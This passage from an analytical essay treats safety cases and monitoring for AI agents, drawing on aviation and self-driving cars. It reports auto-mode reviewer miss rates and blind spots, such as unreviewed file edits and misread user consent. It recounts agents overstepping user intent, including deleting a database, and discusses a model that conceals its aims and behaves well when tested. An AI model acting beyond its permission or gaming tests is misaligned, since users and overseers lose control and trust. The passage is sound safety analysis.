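### An automatic reviewer and its error rates

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, has a second language model review commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without this review. A fast first pass flags doubtful commands, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those. When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

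Anthropic used 10,000 real commands from its staff to measure how often actions were wrongly blocked. To measure how often actions that should have been blocked were allowed, it used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Like the designers of Auto GCAS, Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. An agent that takes 500 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about 42 times with the first pass alone and about twice with both passes. This trade is harder to justify than it was for the F-16, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try again. When an agent works on a live database, stricter blocking would often be worth the delay, and users can add rules that forbid certain actions outright.

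The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

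The miss rate depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous jobs in software operations, where auto mode missed 81% of the risky changes. Many of those changes were edits to project files, which skip the review. The tests may have used different versions of auto mode, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests than the stress test did.

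Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

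In the experiment, human review would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice makes sense if a person reviews a few important actions with full attention. The experiment did not test that kind of review, which is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

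A company can make such attention possible by sending fewer prompts. If 198 of an agent's 200 daily actions are reversible or have narrow limits, a person needs to confirm only the other two. Each prompt should also state the action's consequence, such as "this permanently deletes the live customer database", because few people can judge a long command at a glance.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

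Auto mode resembles the Simplex design but lacks its central feature, a monitor simple enough to verify. The reviewer is itself a language model and may misread a vague request in the same way as the agent it reviews. Permissions, delays and spending limits are much closer to Simplex because a short program that an engineer can check is enough to enforce them. They also work regardless of why the agent acts. However, there is less published evidence about them, and most of it comes from incidents in which they were missing.

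A bigger difference is that many harmful actions look ordinary. The ground is dangerous to every aircraft and a map shows where it is, but no map shows a software agent which files matter. The same command to delete a branch of code may be routine cleanup or may destroy a month of a colleague's work. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it with a command that didn't show whose job it was.

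Engineers can narrow this gap by measuring more. Auto mode now checks whether a project contains unsaved work before it allows a command that could discard it, and whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. A monitor can also check who created a file, how many objects a command affects and whether anyone can undo it. These facts help identify danger but don't cover all of it. For example, a single reversible edit to a price list passes all these checks, but customers may still pay the wrong price for a week.

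An agent also gives less warning than an aircraft. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to intervene because the jet's path shows the danger growing. An agent can take 100 harmless actions and then a disastrous one, so a monitor has to check each action before it runs, or the company has to make the actions reversible.

Some tasks have no safe state to return to. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from an old database to a new one, and a limit stops it halfway. Some customers can log in only to the old system and others only to the new one, so stopping has caused the outage it was meant to prevent. Engineers can often design a safe state into the task, for example by keeping the old database in full use until the new one is complete and checked. The agent can then stop at any point without affecting customers.

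That isn't possible when delay causes harm. If an agent passes urgent messages to a hospital's on-call doctors, blocking a doubtful message could be as dangerous as sending it to the wrong person. The safe alternative must then be a human who can take over at once, and the Waymo blackout shows how quickly such people can fall behind when many requests arrive together. A hospital that can't provide enough people to do this should leave urgent messages to its existing paging system.

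## Arguing that a system is safe enough to release

A company that has analysed its agent's hazards, limited its actions and tested it many times still has to decide whether to release it. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them too.

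A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. "The car can stop before it reaches a pedestrian" is a claim, and a set of braking tests is evidence. The argument is the reason the tests support the claim, for example that they covered wet roads and the car's top speed. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), or UL 4600, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain. It requires a log of hazards but lets the maker choose how to find them, and it doesn't prescribe a design process. "We're not standardizing the product," said Koopman, who helped write the standard, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of its 281 pages list common pitfalls and prompts about what the case should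 address, with the prompts graded from mandatory to recommended. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added trucks.

### A short case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle its refund requests. Each day the shop receives 1,000 requests and pays out about $40,000. In its safety case, the shop claims that wrong refunds will cost no more than about $600 a month, and supports this with three smaller claims.

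| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent wrongly pays fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | It made no wrong payments on 30,000 of last year's requests |
| No refund exceeds $200 | The payment service rejects larger ones, and engineers failed to get past it |
| A malfunctioning agent can't keep paying | The payment service stops all refunds at $60,000 a day |

The argument is that the shop gets 30,000 requests a month, so it should expect at most three wrong payments of up to $200 each. A fuller case would also cover customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. A hazard analysis such as STPA could add claims, and consistency scores like Princeton's could add evidence.

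Two months after release, a customer discovers that the agent refunds anyone who says their parcel arrived empty. Last year nearly everyone who said this was telling the truth, so the agent was right to pay them in the tests. The customer posts the trick online, and soon 20 people a day use it to claim an average of $80 each. The shop loses $48,000 a month, 80 times what the case allowed. Daily payouts rise only to $41,600, well below the limit.

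All the evidence in the table is still correct. The case failed because it depended on an unwritten assumption that future customers would make the same kinds of request as last year's. If the assumption had appeared as a claim, a reviewer could have asked what supported it.

### Why clean tests are not enough

Testing has limits even when customers never change. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

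p = 3/n.

If an agent completes 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, because an agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without one.

Even good agents will often fail this test. An agent that averages one mistake in 20,000 requests, half the rate the shop allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without one. A single mistake raises the number of requests needed to pass to about 47,000.

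The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions of real use. If the shop took 3,000 old requests and reworded each ten times, it would have 30,000 trials but would learn little about kinds of request that weren't among the 3,000. The shop needs a reliable way to recognise a wrong payment too. If its checker catches only half of them, the shop needs 60,000 trials with no detected errors to support the same claim. As with Waymo's software releases, changing the model or its instructions makes the earlier trials weaker evidence.

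The shop can support its claim about the $200 limit with much less work, because an engineer can check the short program that enforces it. A good safety case uses this kind of evidence where possible and keeps large test runs for claims that have no other support.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

The same formula explains a well-known estimate for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimates below use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

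| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone and need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

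Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the need for billions of miles. Young finds that millions would be enough in California, the United States as a whole and China, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The two analyses seem to disagree largely because Young tests cars against a goal of no fatal crashes, which is closest to the first row of the table, while RAND's largest figures are for cars only slightly better than human drivers.

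Fleets have also grown far beyond 100 cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in RAND's first row. The total was over 220 million at the end of March (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would take 16 or 17 months to drive 275 million miles and 55 years to drive 11 billion.

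Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their overall crash rate with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, those rates amount to about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common. Quartz also reports analysts' objections that severe crashes are still few and that the cars drive only on mapped city roads.

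But Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying public passengers. Before a first release, the company has driven only a small fraction of those miles, so its safety case has to rest mainly on something else.

### Harm without a malfunction

Older car-safety standards mostly concern parts that break. ISO 21448, published in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle its situation, as in the Cruise dragging. Engineers call this the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely.

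| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A clear road in daylight | An odd vehicle that nobody planned for, but which the car avoids |
| Unsafe | A type of roadworks that the car misreads in tests | Deep water on a fast road, before a Waymo car drove into it |

Developers have to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. For known scenarios, they can change the design or keep the car out of those situations, then test the result. To find unknown ones, they drive on varied roads, simulate unusual combinations of conditions and study other companies' accidents. Each of Waymo's recalls involved a scenario that the company had failed to identify or fix before release.

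The rate at which a fleet meets new kinds of dangerous scenario gives a rough indication of how many remain unknown, though nobody can count them. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and meets five kinds exactly once each. A standard statistical estimate is that it will meet new kinds at a rate of about five per million miles. If nearly every dangerous scenario the fleet meets is of a kind it has met before, few kinds probably remain unknown, at least on those roads.

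ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It treats training data as part of the design, so a developer has to say what the data must cover and check that they do. For a pedestrian detector, that could mean checking whether the data include people lying on the road or partly hidden by a bumper. The specification also calls for a safety argument about the AI component and for monitoring once the vehicle is in use.

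*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the older standard for malfunctions are not enough for highly automated cars, and that they should be supplemented with a safety case covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. This broader scope seems right for remote assistance, because the Waymo blackout exposed a shortage of staff rather than a flaw in how the cars perceived the road.

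### Testing the case after release

UL 4600 requires companies to keep checking their safety cases against experience, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its case. A measurement that lacks a threshold or a claim, such as how smoothly a car corners, may be useful but isn't a safety performance indicator.

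The refund shop could have used one for its missing assumption, that customers still make the same kinds of request. Last year about five customers a day reported an empty parcel, so the shop could have treated the assumption as false if such reports averaged more than ten a day over a week. When 20 dishonest reports a day arrived on top of the usual five, the seven-day average would have passed ten on the second day.

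This is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before the losses are large. A monthly count of wrong refunds would be a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because they show a problem only after it has caused harm.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator staying within its threshold doesn't prove the claim. The shop's indicator, for example, would miss customers who invented a different story. They also warn that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose a second layer of monitoring to find gaps in the first. If the shop lost $48,000 without a warning from any of its indicators, it would know that it needed another one. The proposal is early work, and they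 don't report a trial of it.

Staged release limits the harm while a company collects this evidence. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove the human specialist from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Only employees would ride at first, and the public would follow. The refund shop could have given the agent 100 requests a day for a month, with a person checking every payment. If all 3,000 went well, the failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000, and the shop could then give the agent more requests a day.

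Some problems appear only at full scale. A trick that works on the agent is less likely to spread online while few customers deal with it, and a small fleet of robotaxis can't overload its remote staff. A company therefore needs to keep monitoring its indicators after the last stage of the release, and to be able to return to an earlier stage.

### Learning from other people's incidents

A company can also learn from failures elsewhere if somebody reports them. The best-known model is American aviation's, where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes the names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The protection does not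 cover crimes or accidents.

People give the system candid accounts because they have little to fear from it. The reports are voluntary, however, so nobody can use them to calculate how often something goes wrong. Compulsory reports are better for that, but they give companies a reason to say as little as possible, as Cruise did after the dragging.

For AI, most of the law concerns compulsory reports, and each of the main duties is narrow.

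| Rule | Start | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model |
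| NHTSA's Standing General Order | June 2021 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU planned a broader reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

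These duties would not have covered several of the most useful warnings. Nobody was hurt when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, so the incident falls outside California's definition. A duty to report crashes does not apply when a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A confidential system for reporting AI near misses, run by a body with no power to punish, would help fill this gap. Companies would still need legal protection for what they disclosed, or their lawyers would probably advise them not to take part.

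### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's recent safety case had failed to address.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

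That assumption resembles the refund shop's. The leak most likely came from an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The fleet had recently been flying more missions with ageing aircraft, so its earlier record came from easier conditions. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a "wake up call".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence paid the Nimrod's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write its safety case, which took four years. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at their home base took part, and few there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that later proved fatal, remained open or poorly controlled.

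Haddon-Cave argued more broadly that military safety cases had become "self-fulfilling prophesies". Their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe and didn't examine how it might be dangerous. Long documents and elaborate diagrams gave readers false confidence. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and noted that an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier.

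### Independent review and a search for counter-evidence

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to reform them. The review recommended short documents written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the aim was to manage risk. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness. According to Feakins and colleagues, however, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

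Independent review alone would not have saved the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that outside consultants often wrote safety cases for aircraft they had never examined, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor can work for the company whose case is being assessed and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The refund shop's case could have passed such an audit. The standard's second edition improved on this by giving the assessor a more substantive role.

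The staff who build and run a system know it best, so they should write the argument that it is safe enough to release. They are rarely the people most willing to doubt the system, so outsiders with the relevant skills should try to find flaws in that argument.

Ratiu and colleagues use a method that gives those outsiders a specific task. For each important claim, they write a "challenge claim" that would undermine it, then look for evidence that the challenge is true. A reviewer might challenge the shop's claim about wrong payments by writing, "There is a story that the agent always believes." The shop could then pay ten people to try to get refunds they weren't owed, with a bonus for each success. They might well have found the empty-parcel trick within a day, whereas testing the agent on another 30,000 of last year's requests would not have exposed it.

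Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one. If ten people look for failures and find none, the agent may be robust, or they may not have thought of everything that thousands of customers will try. The safety case should record who searched, for how long and with what access, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose models have begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Researchers at the institute have drafted templates for different arguments. In an "inability" argument, the developer claims that a model lacks the skill to cause a given harm, such as a serious cyberattack. In a "control" argument, the developer claims that the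 safeguards around a model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the term "safety case" but neglects much of the method behind it. Their main criticism is that developers start too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are one check among many. In their view, most safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found a problem with it. They want developers to start the safety case before training and use it to inform decisions such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

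They come from a field that promotes these methods, but the point about timing is persuasive. The Nimrod's safety case also came decades after the aircraft was designed, when changes were expensive and everyone wanted to hear that the aircraft was safe.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can explain why a wing will hold, but nobody can yet trace most of a model's behaviour to particular training decisions. Records of careful development are therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a wing, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Tests are least reliable for one of the dangers that Feakins and colleagues analyse, a model that appears to share its developers' aims but conceals different ones. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so even a million trials without a failure would not show how it behaves in real use.

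Other critics doubt the whole approach. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer that needs only one compelling case can stop testing once it has written one. Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen and colleagues misread the British military rules they rely on, which require work throughout a system's life.

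That answer is right about the rules, but the Nimrod case shows how far practice can fall short of them. Greenblatt's alternative has a different weakness. The refund shop had plenty of evidence, all correct, and more of the same kind would not have helped. A developer could reduce both problems by stating in the safety case which findings would make it withdraw the model, and by giving outsiders enough access to look for those findings.
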